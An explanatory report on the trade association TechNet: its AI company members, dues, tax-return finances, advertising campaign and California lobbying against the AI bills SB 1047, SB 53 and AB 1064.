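# TechNet: its AI company members, their dues and its lobbying spending

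## What TechNet is and which AI companies belong to it

TechNet is a trade association, a nonprofit that American technology companies fund to represent their shared interests. It dates from 1997 and falls under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which covers business leagues and chambers of commerce. Member companies pay dues, and TechNet's staff lobby legislators and officials to pass, amend or stop bills. TechNet's *Our Story* lists members in information technology, AI, e-commerce, the gig economy, energy, transport, cybersecurity, venture capital and finance, with more than five million employees between them. TechNet has ten offices, including one in Washington and seven in state capitals such as Sacramento, California.

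In Washington, TechNet's lobbyists meet members of Congress and officials, and a committee of member companies meets monthly to review pending federal bills. Each spring, the association brings in senior executives for a day of meetings called TechNet Day. It also runs political action committees, which collect donations and pass them to candidates. The state operation is the larger selling point. TechNet employs eight regional directors and a deputy, and hires contract lobbyists in the states that matter most to it. It says it engaged on 808 state bills in 2025, with its position "prevailing 87 percent of the time", but it does not define prevailing. Most state bills fail regardless of lobbying, so an association that opposes many of them will have a high success rate even with modest influence.

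Much of the interest in TechNet's AI lobbying concerns three California bills, all of which TechNet opposed. SB 1047 would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest AI models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. AB 1064 dealt with children's use of AI chatbots, and Newsom vetoed it in October 2025.

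The federal counterpart is preemption, in which federal law overrides state AI laws. In 2025 Congress considered a temporary version, a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state and local AI rules, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce published a coalition letter urging senators to support it. The Senate removed the moratorium from a budget bill that July, but preemption remained under discussion.

TechNet does not oppose every state law on AI. In October 2025 its director for Texas and the South presented the association's principles to New Mexico legislators in slides titled *Supporting Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence*. Under those principles, states should pass privacy laws before AI laws, rely on existing legal powers where they can, and restrict only specific uses with a clearly demonstrated risk of unacceptable harm. TechNet ended up neutral on a broad Texas AI act that prohibits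 a list of intentional harms. It also pointed to a Nebraska law that bars insurers from denying care based solely on an AI system's output, as an example of addressing one aspect of AI within a wider reform. A bill like SB 1047, which places duties on a developer because of the size of its model, fits poorly with those principles whatever its details.

### How the AI companies joined

TechNet announced OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, as a new member on 24 January 2024. Scale AI, which prepares training data for other companies' models, joined in the same batch, along with the identity-verification firm Socure and the self-driving truck developer Stack AV. Linda Moore, TechNet's president and chief executive, said in the release that OpenAI and Scale AI strengthened the association's position as the leading US organisation working with lawmakers on AI rules.

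Anthropic, the developer of Claude, followed on 6 June 2024. TechNet announced its membership together with that of the payments company Block, the pet-care marketplace Rover and the venture fund SV Angel. In the published statement, Moore this time did not mention AI rules and spoke only of policies to help the country "win the next era of innovation". OpenAI and Anthropic were both members that summer, when TechNet lobbied against SB 1047, a bill then before the California legislature.

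On 1 October 2024, two days after Newsom's veto, TechNet added its next AI members: Cohere, which builds language models for businesses; ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices; and TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Shopify and the College Board were in the same group. According to Axios' *TechNet's new members include chips, AI companies* (2024), growing companies make such moves when they find that Congress is discussing their business and want an association's help fighting bills they dislike. Axios noted that Cohere might fall under any new AI regulation and that ElevenLabs had a stake in debates over transparency and creative workers' jobs. TechNet added Liquid AI, another model developer, on 8 May 2025, while SB 53 and AB 1064 were pending in Sacramento.

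The exact dates when some later members joined are missing, but the order of TechNet's notices narrows them down. TechNet announced Runway, which builds AI models for film and video, alongside the identity firms ID.me and Persona in a release that put its membership at over 100 companies. *Member Announcements* places that release after Liquid AI's and before a December 2025 notice about Etsy's chief executive. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, appears in TechNet's *Media* listing directly after a recap of TechNet Day on 18 March 2026. The recap refers to the event as "last week", which puts CoreWeave's entry in late March 2026 at the earliest.

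TechNet welcomed Nebius, another AI cloud company, together with the data-centre operator QTS, the chat platform Discord and the fleet-software company Samsara. None of the four appears in the member announcements up to December 2025, so they probably joined in 2026. TechNet also brought in Reflection, a developer of open models, with two vehicle-technology companies, Lytx and Waabi. Reflection is also absent from those announcements, so it probably joined in 2026 too.

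### Which of them are members now

A membership announcement from 2024 is weaker evidence of membership in late 2026 than it looks, because companies leave. TechNet's *Member Announcements* for earlier years put the total at 100 members during 2022. TechNet then announced thirty new members up to May 2025, but its New Mexico slides from that October still gave the total as 100. The number is presumably rounded, but many members must still have left or merged. TechNet's lists of announcements include new members and board appointments, but not departures.

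Google and Amazon clearly belong to TechNet. Both have executives on its board of directors, called the Executive Council, according to a TechNet release dated 30 June 2026. On 20 November 2026, TechNet announced that Jennifer Newstead, Apple's general counsel and head of government affairs, had joined the Council.

TechNet's account of TechNet Day is good evidence that OpenAI was still a member more than two years after joining. TechNet (2026) described the participants as leaders of member companies and thanked ten executives by name for advocating its priorities on 18 March, including Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs. A caption also identifies Lehane in a group photograph from the White House visit.

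No similarly recent source confirms Anthropic's membership, and the latest dated evidence is the announcement of June 2024. TechNet did take Anthropic's side in 2026, when the Pentagon, now the Department of War, moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk. The association urged the administration to reconsider, joined three other trade groups in a brief to the court hearing Anthropic's lawsuit, and on 28 August, according to TechNet, welcomed a district court's ruling against the designation. An association would do this for a member, but it might equally do so for an outsider if the precedent worried other companies, and TechNet does not call Anthropic a member in these notices. Anthropic's continued membership seems likely, but this is an inference.

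Microsoft was probably not a member in the year to June 2024. Its own list, *Trade Association (501c6) Memberships FY24*, includes ITI, a rival technology association, but not TechNet. The lowest payment band on the list starts at $25,000, so a smaller payment would not appear, but a company of Microsoft's size would probably pay at least that much. The list does not cover later years.

It is unconfirmed whether Meta and Nvidia are members. Neither is among the new members that TechNet announced from mid-2022 to the end of 2025, but either could have joined earlier, since Google and Amazon are members and are not among those announced either. Readers who need the answer for a particular day can check the member page on TechNet's website.

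The table groups the companies by their main role in AI. Google and Amazon could each fit in two groups, since both develop models and run large cloud services.

| Group | Company | Latest dated evidence of membership |
|---|---|---|
| Model developers | Google | Executive Council seat, 30 June 2026 |
| | OpenAI | TechNet Day, 18 March 2026 |
| | Anthropic | Joined 6 June 2024 |
| | Cohere, ElevenLabs | Joined 1 October 2024 |
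| | Liquid AI | Joined 8 May 2025 |
| | Runway | Joined between May and December 2025 |
| | Reflection | Joined, probably in 2026 |
| | Meta | Unconfirmed |
| Chip makers | TSMC | Joined 1 October 2024 |
| | Samsung Semiconductor | Joined in 2022 |
| | Nvidia | Unconfirmed |
| Cloud and data centres | Amazon | Executive Council seat, 30 June 2026 |
| | CoreWeave | Joined in spring 2026 |
| | Nebius, QTS | Joined, probably in 2026 |
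| | Microsoft | Unconfirmed; probably not a member in fiscal 2024 |
| Other | Scale AI (training data) | Joined 24 January 2024 |
| | Apple (devices) | Executive Council seat, 20 November 2026 |

Excluding the three unconfirmed companies, the table lists sixteen of TechNet's members, out of a little over 100. Some older members may belong in the table too, so at most about 85 are outside AI, and the exact number depends on what counts as an AI company. Between January 2024 and 2026, TechNet announced at least 36 new members. Twelve of them are in the table, and another six build self-driving vehicles or delivery robots. The other half includes the ticket marketplace StubHub, the dating company Bumble and the construction firm Clayco. Most of the companies in that half use AI in some way, but a safety law for frontier developers would hardly affect them.

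TechNet's members pay dues, and TechNet lobbies in the name of all of them. Membership is still poor evidence of what a company thinks about a given bill. Anthropic, for example, endorsed SB 53 while TechNet was opposing it. An outsider can't read a company's silence as dissent either, because part of an association's appeal is that it can oppose a bill without any single member having to do so in public.

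### Who governs TechNet

Some members have much more say than others. The Executive Council acts as the board and elects the association's chair and vice chair. When Aparna Bawa of Zoom became chair for 2025–26, TechNet explained that both positions last two years. Members below the Council are either voting or non-voting. TechNet did not say which OpenAI or Anthropic would be when it announced them as members.

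In April 2025, while SB 53 and AB 1064 were before the California legislature, TechNet listed nine people on the Council. Two came from large AI companies: Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs and chief legal officer, and David Zapolsky, who holds a similar post at Amazon. The other seven came from Zoom, Intuit, Nasdaq, Box, CrowdSmart and two investment firms, Kleiner Perkins and TechNexus. Walker and Zapolsky kept their seats when the Council changed the following year and Mamoon Hamid of Kleiner Perkins became chair.

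OpenAI and Anthropic had no seat in that period. The Council members TechNet listed in June 2026 included nobody from either company, or from Meta, Microsoft or Nvidia. Apple joined the board in November, becoming the third very large technology company on it, but the companies that do little except develop frontier models still had no seat. Judging by the board's membership, Google and Amazon are better placed than OpenAI or Anthropic to shape TechNet's positions on AI.

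A company without a Council seat can still make its views heard. TechNet describes the positions it lobbies for as "member-endorsed", and its monthly federal committee meetings allow discussion of priority bills. TechNet Day also gives companies outside the Council access closer to that of Council members. Lehane took part in the 2026 event alongside Walker and Zapolsky. The executives met White House officials, including Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and then members of Congress (30 according to TechNet's account of the day, nearly 40 according to its membership page).

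The group urged House Republicans to support a bipartisan federal framework on AI that would include preemption "while preserving a role for states in protecting consumers". Executives and TechNet staff told House Democrats that the lack of a federal AI standard was a barrier to American innovation. TechNet attributes these arguments to the executives as a group and quotes none of them. Its account therefore confirms that OpenAI sent a senior executive to a lobbying day where preemption was on the agenda, but not what Lehane personally argued for.

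## What members pay and what the tax return shows

The best public record of TechNet's money is its Form 990, the annual tax return that US nonprofits must make public. The latest one available covers calendar year 2024, and TechNet's chief financial officer, Patricia Albertson, signed it on 4 November 2025. According to Siviq's *Technology Network*, a page that republishes the return's data, TechNet took in $15,752,072 that year. Of this, $15,111,741, or 96 percent, was program service revenue, the form's category for income from an organisation's main activities, and TechNet labelled all of it as dues. Most of the rest was investment income.

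TechNet split its 2024 dues into $9,010,289 of "membership dues" and $6,101,452 of "supplemental dues", a term the return doesn't define. Siviq's *Technology Network DBA Technet*, which covers 2021, lists $5,992,147 in membership dues and $383,992 in "special assessments", probably an earlier name for the same sort of extra payment. If so, ordinary dues grew by half between 2021 and 2024, while the extra payments grew sixteenfold and accounted for about two-thirds of the total increase. Every member presumably pays ordinary dues, but a handful of large companies could have paid most of the supplements.

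As of June 2026, Siviq listed no 2025 return for TechNet. That was still early, because a nonprofit that reports by calendar year can extend its deadline to mid-November, and Cause IQ's *TechNet* shows that the tax authority received each of the 2021 to 2023 returns between August and November of the following year. Siviq's *Patricia Albertson* lists a 2025 return, but it belongs to the TechNet Foundation, a separate organisation of which Albertson is also an officer. The available returns therefore cover the year of SB 1047 but not 2025, the year of SB 53, AB 1064 and the proposed federal moratorium.

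### Growth before the AI bills

| Year | Revenue | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4,295,114 | $26,878 |
| 2021 | $6,384,516 | $2,089,402 |
| 2022 | $10,440,950 | $4,056,434 |
| 2023 | $13,678,213 | $3,237,263 |
| 2024 | $15,752,072 | $2,073,859 |

TechNet's revenue stayed between $3.5 million and $4.9 million from 2012 to 2020, then more than tripled in four years. Most of this growth came too early for AI to explain it easily. More than half of the increase since 2020 had happened by the end of 2022, a month after ChatGPT's release, and about 82 percent had happened by the end of 2023, before the fight over SB 1047 and before OpenAI or Anthropic joined.

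The biggest increase came in 2022, which TechNet does not explain on its return. Antitrust is one possible reason. The Tech Oversight Project's *Amazon's DC Influence Operation* (2023), a report critical of the company, describes Amazon as relying on outside groups to promote its views, especially on antitrust and new regulation. AI is a better explanation for part of the growth in 2023, when TechNet launched a large AI campaign, and in 2024.

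### The tax rule behind the lobbying figure

A company can normally deduct its trade association dues as a business expense. But section 162(e) of the US tax code bars deductions for lobbying and political spending, even when a company pays an association to do the lobbying. The rule covers attempts to influence legislation, taking part in election campaigns, and attempts to sway the public on elections, bills or referendums. It also covers direct contact with certain senior federal officials to influence their decisions.

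An association can therefore tell members what share of their dues it expects to spend on these activities, so that they don't deduct it. If it doesn't, it must pay a tax, known as the proxy tax, on the amount its members should not have deducted.

TechNet reported $3,562,396 in nondeductible lobbying costs for 2024, about 23.6 percent of its $15,111,741 in dues. If a member paid $100,000 in dues, about $23,600 would not be deductible, which would add roughly $5,000 to its tax bill at the federal corporate rate of 21 percent. That amount is trivial for a large company, so the rule probably does little to discourage lobbying through associations. The rule is useful to outsiders mainly because it forces the association to publish a total.

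The percentage in the notice to members is an estimate, so it can differ slightly from the final one. In 2021 TechNet notified members that $1,576,326 of their $6,305,306 in dues, or 25 percent, was nondeductible. The actual amount was $1,612,486. TechNet carried the difference of $36,160 over to the next year's estimate, so none of it was subject to the proxy tax. Siviq labels TechNet "subject to proxy tax" for 2021 and 2024, but the label corresponds to a question on the form about whether the organisation receives dues, and does not show that TechNet paid the tax.

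The $3,562,396 includes staff time and outside lobbyists, and it combines spending on lobbying Congress and all the states. TechNet does not have to break it down by place or subject, so the amount spent on AI is unknown.

### What individual companies disclose

TechNet's tax return doesn't list what each member paid. Nonprofits report large donors on a separate schedule, but TechNet treats its members' payments as revenue from services and reported no contributions for 2024. Based on about 100 members, the average payment was $90,000 in ordinary dues, or $150,000 with the supplements. The average is a poor guide to what Google or a small start-up pays, since associations commonly charge larger companies more.

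Some companies publish their own lists of the associations they support. These are voluntary, and each company sets its own rules:

| Company | What it publishes | What is known about TechNet |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Names of groups that received $10,000 or more | At least $10,000 in 2022 |
| Google | Names of the groups that received the most | No amount |
| Microsoft | Payment bands and nondeductible amounts | Not on the list for fiscal 2024 |

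The Amazon figure, from the Tech Oversight Project, is a minimum that matches Amazon's reporting threshold, so the real payment could have been many times larger. Amazon's *2025 U.S. Political Engagement Policy and Statement* keeps the same threshold and counts only payments made through the company's public policy office. A shareholder proposal published by ICCR, a coalition of investors, included the complaint that Amazon had named 656 groups for 2023 without disclosing how much it paid them or how much of the money went to lobbying.

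Amazon does disclose exact amounts for campaign contributions. In 2025, separately from its dues, it gave $50,000 to TechNet's political action committee in California and $5,000 to the one in Illinois. Amazon spent about $17.73 million on its own federal lobbying that year, more than TechNet's entire revenue in 2024.

Google limits its 2025 list to politically engaged groups that receive "the most substantial contributions" from its US policy team. Microsoft's list covers payments by its legal and external affairs department, and the company asks associations what share is nondeductible once those payments reach $25,000. As of June 2026, the newest list on Microsoft's *Public policy engagement* page was for fiscal 2024. There is no known figure for what OpenAI, Anthropic, Apple, Meta or Nvidia has paid TechNet.

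Payments to ITI, TechNet's rival, give a rough idea of the scale of dues. Accenture's *Fiscal Year 2024 U.S. Trade Association 501(c)(6) Memberships* lists a payment of $250,000 to ITI, of which $43,750 (17.5 percent) went to lobbying. Microsoft disclosed only that it paid ITI between $100,000 and $499,000, but gave the nondeductible part as $81,375. If the same 17.5 percent applied, Microsoft paid exactly $465,000, a round figure that suggests the assumption is right. If a TechNet member published its nondeductible amount for 2024, multiplying it by about 4.2 would give the member's payment.

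Impala's *Technology Network*, a page on a site about nonprofit funding, has a much larger figure that is probably a mistake. Its AI-generated summary lists a $994,600 contribution to TechNet from the Business Software Alliance (BSA), another trade association. The funding table on the same page puts BSA's total at only about $15,000, with 2017 as the only year given, and shows this as 2 percent of the funding on record. Since $15,000 is about 1.5 percent of $994,600, the larger figure may be the total from all funders. It can be checked against BSA's own Form 990, where nonprofits must list grants of more than $5,000 to other US organisations, and should not be used unless that return supports it.

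### Spending on persuasion

TechNet spent $15,732,078 in 2024, about $20,000 less than it took in. That included $6,898,710 on staff pay and benefits, $3,738,410 on public relations and $1,978,006 on lobbying fees. The lobbying figure covers outside lobbyists but not TechNet's own.

In 2021 TechNet spent $628,144 on lobbying fees and $164,626 on public relations. By 2024 its lobbying fees had tripled, while its public relations spending had grown about 23-fold and become the larger of the two.

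The same shift is visible in payments to TechNet's largest contractors. The 2023 figures below come from Intellispect, another site that republishes tax returns.

| Contractor | Type of work reported | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision Strategies | Public relations | $870,000 | $2,302,312 |
| Pier 91 Media | Public relations | $535,000 | $1,160,000 |
| Firehouse Strategies | Advocacy and public relations | $580,000 | $982,000 |
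| Crossroads Strategies | Advocacy | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Avoq | Advocacy | Not in top five | $180,000 |
| American Future Fund | Public relations | $301,563 | $100,000 or less |

The five largest contractors in 2024 all had Washington addresses, and no other contractor received more than $100,000. Crossroads and Avoq together account for $420,000 of the $1,978,006 in lobbying fees. Even if all of Firehouse's work was lobbying, at least $576,000 must have gone to firms that received $100,000 or less each. This fits TechNet's practice of hiring contract lobbyists in several state capitals.

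Much of the public relations spending falls outside the tax definition of lobbying. If all the lobbying fees count towards the nondeductible total of $3,562,396, only $1,584,390 of it is left for other spending. In that case, at least $2.15 million of the public relations spending must have been deductible, and probably more, because the remainder must also cover the time of TechNet's own lobbyists. An advertisement about the benefits of AI can fall outside the definition if it takes no position on legislation, even if its sponsor hopes it will make voters and legislators less keen on regulation.

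### The "AI for America" campaign

On 24 July 2023, TechNet announced "AI for America", a $25 million public affairs campaign of advertising, social media, events and advocacy. TechNet said it was funding the campaign itself. Its president, Linda Moore, complained that recent discussion of AI had focused too much on "hypotheticals" and too little on how people were already using it. The campaign began on 25 July with an event on Capitol Hill, where the speakers included a research director from Google DeepMind.

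The White House had obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies the week before, and Senate leaders were working on a framework for legislation. Axios saw the campaign as part of an effort to head off burdensome laws by persuading people that AI "isn't all scary". It also listed Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Snap as TechNet members, which is good evidence that Meta belonged in mid-2023 but not that it still does. OpenAI and Anthropic had not joined yet, so the campaign was not originally theirs.

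The first advertisement, "What If", appeared in December 2023 on television and online in the Washington area. It presented AI as a way to help solve major problems and stressed that companies should develop it responsibly. TechNet described this first round as a six-figure campaign, meaning less than $1 million, and promised to expand it to other markets.

In early 2024 TechNet followed it with "This is AI", an advertisement that ran on cable television and online in California, Colorado, Florida, New York and Washington, D.C. It showed doctors using AI to detect cancer and scientists using it to predict severe weather. Moore explained that TechNet chose these places because they were considering AI legislation, and that the advertisements would help it "engage with policymakers and their constituents". She also said a federal framework was still the best way to avoid a patchwork of state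 laws. The announcement shows that TechNet was advertising in California to influence the debate on AI laws in the year of SB 1047, but it named no bill, so it doesn't prove that the campaign was against SB 1047 in particular.

TechNet had probably not spent close to $25 million on the AI for America campaign by the end of 2024. That sum is 1.6 times its 2024 revenue, and the announcements set no period for spending it. TechNet's total expenses across 2023 and 2024 were $28.2 million, including $12.8 million for pay and benefits. Even if everything else, including rent and lobbying fees, had gone to the campaign, the total would have been $15.3 million. Counting staff time could bring the total closer to $25 million, but only if TechNet attributed most of its work to the campaign.

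Payments to contractors give a more realistic upper limit on campaign spending. Precision, Pier 91, Firehouse and American Future Fund received about $6.7 million in reported payments over the two years, or 27 percent of the announced sum. TechNet's returns do not link these payments to the campaign, and some of the money surely paid for other work. Smaller suppliers could add to the total, but probably not enough to change this estimate much.

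TechNet could have spent more in 2025 and 2026, although it had no reserve large enough to cover the rest. At the end of 2024 it held $13.7 million in cash, but it also owed members $9.8 million in services, apparently mostly for dues paid in advance. Its net assets were only $4.0 million. Member companies may also have paid for some advertising directly, which would not appear in TechNet's accounts. The 2025 return should narrow the possibilities. If it shows that the main communications contractors received about as much as in 2024, the visible total would be about $11 million, still less than half of what TechNet announced.

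## Lobbying spending reported in California

California collects its own lobbying figures, separate from the nationwide total on TechNet's tax return. Organisations that employ a lobbyist there or hire a lobbying firm must report to the Secretary of State every quarter, and the state publishes these reports in a database called Cal-Access. The Fair Political Practices Commission (2023), the state's lobbying regulator, listed TechNet as one of these "lobbyist employers" for the 2023–24 legislative session, under the number 1300926.

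### What a lobbying report contains

According to the Fair Political Practices Commission's *Lobbying Manual* (2019), the total has four parts:

- the pay and expenses of the organisation's own lobbyists, counting only the share of their time that goes to lobbying
- fees to outside lobbying firms
- "activity expenses", such as meals and receptions for officials
- "other payments to influence", which include office overheads, research, advertising and the pay of other staff who spend at least a tenth of their time in a month on lobbying

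Advertising counts as lobbying spending if it urges people to contact officials about a bill. *Lobbying* (2016), a guidance sheet from the regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission, gives the example of a company that pays $100,000 for commercials asking the public to call their legislators. The company must report the full sum as advertising, even though $10,000 paid for strategy advice. It must also name any firm that received $2,500 or more in the quarter.

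The organisation also lists the bills on which it "actively lobbied", meaning that its employees or its lobbying firm contacted officials directly or had instructions to do so. Bills it only monitored don't belong on the list. The list gives bill numbers but no amounts or positions. *The data center backlash is here* (Ortiz and Johnson, 2026) explains that state law requires a quarterly total but no breakdown by bill.

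TechNet lobbies on many bills at once. CalMatters' *Tech Net*, a profile in its Digital Democracy database, has 88 entries for TechNet's positions on bills. On 2 July 2024 alone, TechNet's lobbyists testified on at least nine bills, on subjects ranging from pupils' use of social media to police search warrants. So even an exact total for that quarter would not show what TechNet spent on SB 1047.

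California also defines lobbying differently from tax law. Its definition includes attempts to influence state agencies' regulations, while the tax rule covers contact with executive officials only at the federal level. Subtracting a California total from TechNet's nationwide nondeductible lobbying cost would therefore not give the exact amount it spent elsewhere.

### Why members' reports leave out their dues

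Google, Amazon and Meta file their own California reports, but these don't have to include dues to TechNet. According to the regulator's manual, a company's dues to a "bona fide association", such as a trade association, don't count as payments to influence legislation, even if the association spends part of them on lobbying in Sacramento.

Unlike companies, government agencies must itemise dues of $250 or more to any association that spends at least $15,000 a quarter, or a tenth of its total spending, on influencing the state. TechNet almost certainly meets that threshold, so its members' dues would be public if California applied the same rule to companies.

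Payments to a lobbying coalition, a group whose members share the cost of lobbying, are public. Each member must name the coalition in its own report and give the amount it paid, and the coalition must list every member's payments. TechNet is a permanent association that also provides other services, so the rule on dues presumably applies to it instead.

The exemption for dues does not cover every payment a company makes to an association. Google reported paying $7 million in one quarter of 2024 to the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association that was running advertisements against bills Google opposed. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill, officially* revealed that Google also reported paying TechNet $2,500 in 2025. Companies have to name the recipient of payments starting at exactly that amount. Since dues are exempt, the payment was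 probably for something else, such as an event.

It is less clear whether the exemption covers the $6.1 million in "supplemental dues" that TechNet collected in 2024. If these count as ordinary dues, members can leave them out. The case for leaving them out would be weaker if a member paid them specifically for lobbying in California.

### TechNet's totals

TechNet reported about $200,000 in lobbying in Sacramento for the first half of 2025, according to The Tech Oversight Project's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech’s Super PAC Surge*, a newsletter sent the day after Newsom signed SB 53. Chamber of Progress, another technology industry group, reported about the same, and CCIA reported $60,000. No other figure for TechNet is available. Its quarterly and annual totals for 2024 and 2025 are unconfirmed, as are any figures for 2026.

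| Period | TechNet's California total | Decisions on the three bills |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | Unconfirmed | Legislature passed SB 1047; Newsom vetoed it |
| January–June 2025 | About $200,000, according to Tech Oversight | None final |
| July–September 2025 | Unconfirmed | Legislature passed SB 53 and AB 1064; Newsom signed SB 53 |
| October–December 2025 | Unconfirmed | Newsom vetoed AB 1064 |

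There is little reason to suspect that Tech Oversight exaggerated the $200,000 figure. The group was campaigning for AB 1064 at the time and had a reason to make the industry's spending look large, but the sum is modest and anyone can check it against the public filings. It equals 11 percent of TechNet's nationwide nondeductible lobbying cost, which averaged $1.78 million per half-year in 2024. That is a believable share for one state, if a little low for the one with the most important AI bills.

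The figure is rounded and combines the two quarters. For exact totals, readers can look up TechNet's number in Cal-Access and use the latest version of each report. Capitol Weekly warns in its analysis of the filings that later amendments can change the totals.

Wu (2025) reports in *Lawmakers Eye 2026 for AI Data Center Bills* that technology companies together spent at least $2.5 million lobbying Sacramento in the same six months. TechNet was therefore a fairly small spender even before the companies increased their own lobbying later in the year.

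### TechNet's case against the three bills

SB 1047 would have required developers to test any model that cost more than $100 million to train, before and after release, and to be able to shut it down completely. More than 150 organisations and individuals opposed it, outnumbering supporters by over three to one, according to Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*.

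CalMatters' database lists TechNet as an opponent of SB 1047 but does not include the group's reasons. The most likely reason is its principle that states should restrict only uses of AI with a clearly demonstrated risk. Chamber of Progress was blunter, calling the bill "based on science fiction fantasies".

Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, and his allies replied that the dangers were real and that they wanted safeguards against an AI system causing mass casualties or crippling critical infrastructure. A state that waits until a risk is clearly demonstrated can do little to prevent the first disaster, so the two sides disagreed about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts, as well as the bill's details. Landon Klein of the Future of Life Institute, which backed the bill, also argued that venture capital firms had mobilised a network of AI companies, making opposition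 look stronger than it was among the public.

SB 53, also by Wiener, was narrower than SB 1047. It requires transparency from large developers and protects whistleblowers, but omits SB 1047's testing and shutdown duties. TechNet still opposed it. Its specific objections are unconfirmed, but Linda Moore's argument against a patchwork of state laws applies equally to transparency rules. The complaint about undemonstrated risks is weaker against SB 53, since a company that has to publish its safety framework can still build and release what it likes. Tech Oversight welcomed the law as a major step towards holding large technology companies accountable.

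AB 1064 would have prohibited companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots were "foreseeably capable" of encouraging self-harm or violence, or of sexually explicit interactions. After the governor vetoed the bill, Robert Boykin, TechNet's executive director for California and the Southwest, said in a statement that TechNet shared the bill's goal but thought the bill would fail to achieve it. He also said the bill threatened students' access to AI learning tools and to potentially life-saving medical treatments and crisis services.

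The phrase "foreseeably capable" could cover most general-purpose chatbots, because users can push them into saying things their developers tried to prevent. A cautious company might therefore conclude that it could comply only by barring children from its chatbot. Newsom made a similar argument in his veto letter, writing that the restrictions were so broad they could lead to "a total ban" on AI use by minors.

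The bill's supporters thought this was a misreading. Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group that sponsored AB 1064, said in its statement *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) that the bill would have required companion chatbots to meet fundamental safety requirements before companies offered them to minors. The group blamed the veto on a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had also backed the bill.

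TechNet also bought advertising against AB 1064. According to Tech Oversight, these advertisements expressly opposed the bill, unlike TechNet's AI for America advertisements, which named no bill. The newsletter did not give the cost of the AB 1064 advertisements, but it reported that the American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had spent at least $50,000 on more than 90 digital advertisements in California over three months. If TechNet's advertisements asked people to contact Newsom or their legislators, its reports for the second half of 2025 should include their cost and the name of any firm that received $2,500 or more.

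### Whether spending rose when the bills were decided

The $200,000 covers the months before the final votes on SB 53 and AB 1064. There is no figure for the months that followed, so it is not known whether TechNet spent more in the quarters when the bills were decided.

An increase from spring to summer would be weak evidence anyway, because California's legislature makes many of its final decisions in August and September. All interests together paid lobbying firms more than $84 million from July to September 2024, according to Capitol Weekly's *Spending on lobbying firms topped $550 million*. That was 3 percent more than in the previous quarter and the highest quarterly total of the session up to then. Payments in the same months of 2025 were also higher than in either of the two quarters before.

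A better test would compare TechNet's July–September totals for 2024 and 2025 with the same quarter of 2023, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. For AB 1064, the comparison would also need October to December, because Newsom vetoed the bill in October and lobbying firms report their fees in the quarter they receive them. Even then, a flat total would not show that TechNet took little interest, because salaried lobbyists and firms on a fixed monthly fee cost the same however busy they are.

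For TechNet's largest members, the increases are clear:

| Company | Period | California lobbying |
|---|---|---|
| Google | July–September 2024 | $10.7 million |
| Amazon | July–September 2024 | Over $918,000 |
| Meta | July–September 2024 | Nearly $366,000 |
| Google | 2025, as disclosed by September | Nearly $700,000 |
| Google | All of 2025 | Over $3 million |
| Meta | January–June 2025 | $219,800 |
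| Meta | All of 2025 | At least $4.6 million |

Google's $10.7 million was nearly 90 times its spending in the same quarter of 2023, according to CalMatters (2024), and three times TechNet's nondeductible lobbying cost nationwide for all of 2024. Most of that money was unrelated to AI safety. Google gave $7 million to CCIA and $2.75 million to the California Taxpayers Association, and both groups ran advertisements against two bills that would have made large platforms pay for news.

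That leaves about $950,000 for everything else Google lobbied on that quarter, when it listed more than 30 bills. This was more than three times its quarterly average of $261,000 in the first half of the year, so SB 1047 may explain part of the increase. Wiener did not think Google had lobbied especially hard inside the Capitol. "It was not a tidal wave of activity," he said, adding that the company campaigned against his bill much more online.

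Amazon's spending that quarter was its highest on record and triple the amount a year earlier, so the season alone doesn't explain the increase. But Amazon, like Google, would have had to pay under the news bills. The bills listed in its reports also give little indication of when it lobbied on each one. California Target Book shows that Amazon's report for October to December 2024 listed SB 1047, which Newsom had already vetoed, alongside alcohol and warehouse policy.

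Meta's spending grew even faster in 2025. It reported spending $219,800 in the first half of the year (Wolffe, *Calif. Gov. Gavin Newsom faces tidal wave of tech money*), close to TechNet's figure for the same period. Route Fifty (2026) put Meta's full-year total at $4.6 million or more, far above any previous year, so about 95 percent of the money came in the second half.

The Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) found a similar jump at Google, and both companies listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Assembly member who wrote the bill, claimed that social media companies spent over $1 million on new lobbyists to fight her in the last week of the session. The newspaper found this hard to verify in detail but thought the totals gave her claim some support.

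Lobbyists had other bills to work on besides AB 1064, including ones on social media warning labels and browser privacy that reached Newsom at about the same time. In *The United States*, the Dutch research organisation SOMO's account of technology lobbying, an advocate recalled around a hundred people lobbying at the Capitol in the final days of the 2025 session. By her count, half of them were there to defeat a single bill on automated decisions. SOMO names TechNet among the groups lobbying alongside technology companies.

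### Where members disagreed with TechNet

Within months of joining TechNet, Anthropic disagreed with it over SB 1047, which TechNet wanted defeated. After Wiener amended the bill in response to industry feedback, Anthropic wrote to Newsom that it was "substantially improved", to the point where its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The letter did not endorse the bill. Anthropic went further in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53.

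OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, as TechNet did. Their positions on the bills of 2025 are harder to establish:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | AB 1064 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TechNet | Against | Against | Against |
| Anthropic | Benefits probably outweigh costs | For | Unconfirmed |
| OpenAI | Against | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Google | Against | No public position by September 2025 | Lobbied on it; no public position by September 2025 |
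| Meta | Against | Unconfirmed | Lobbied on it; declined to give a position |

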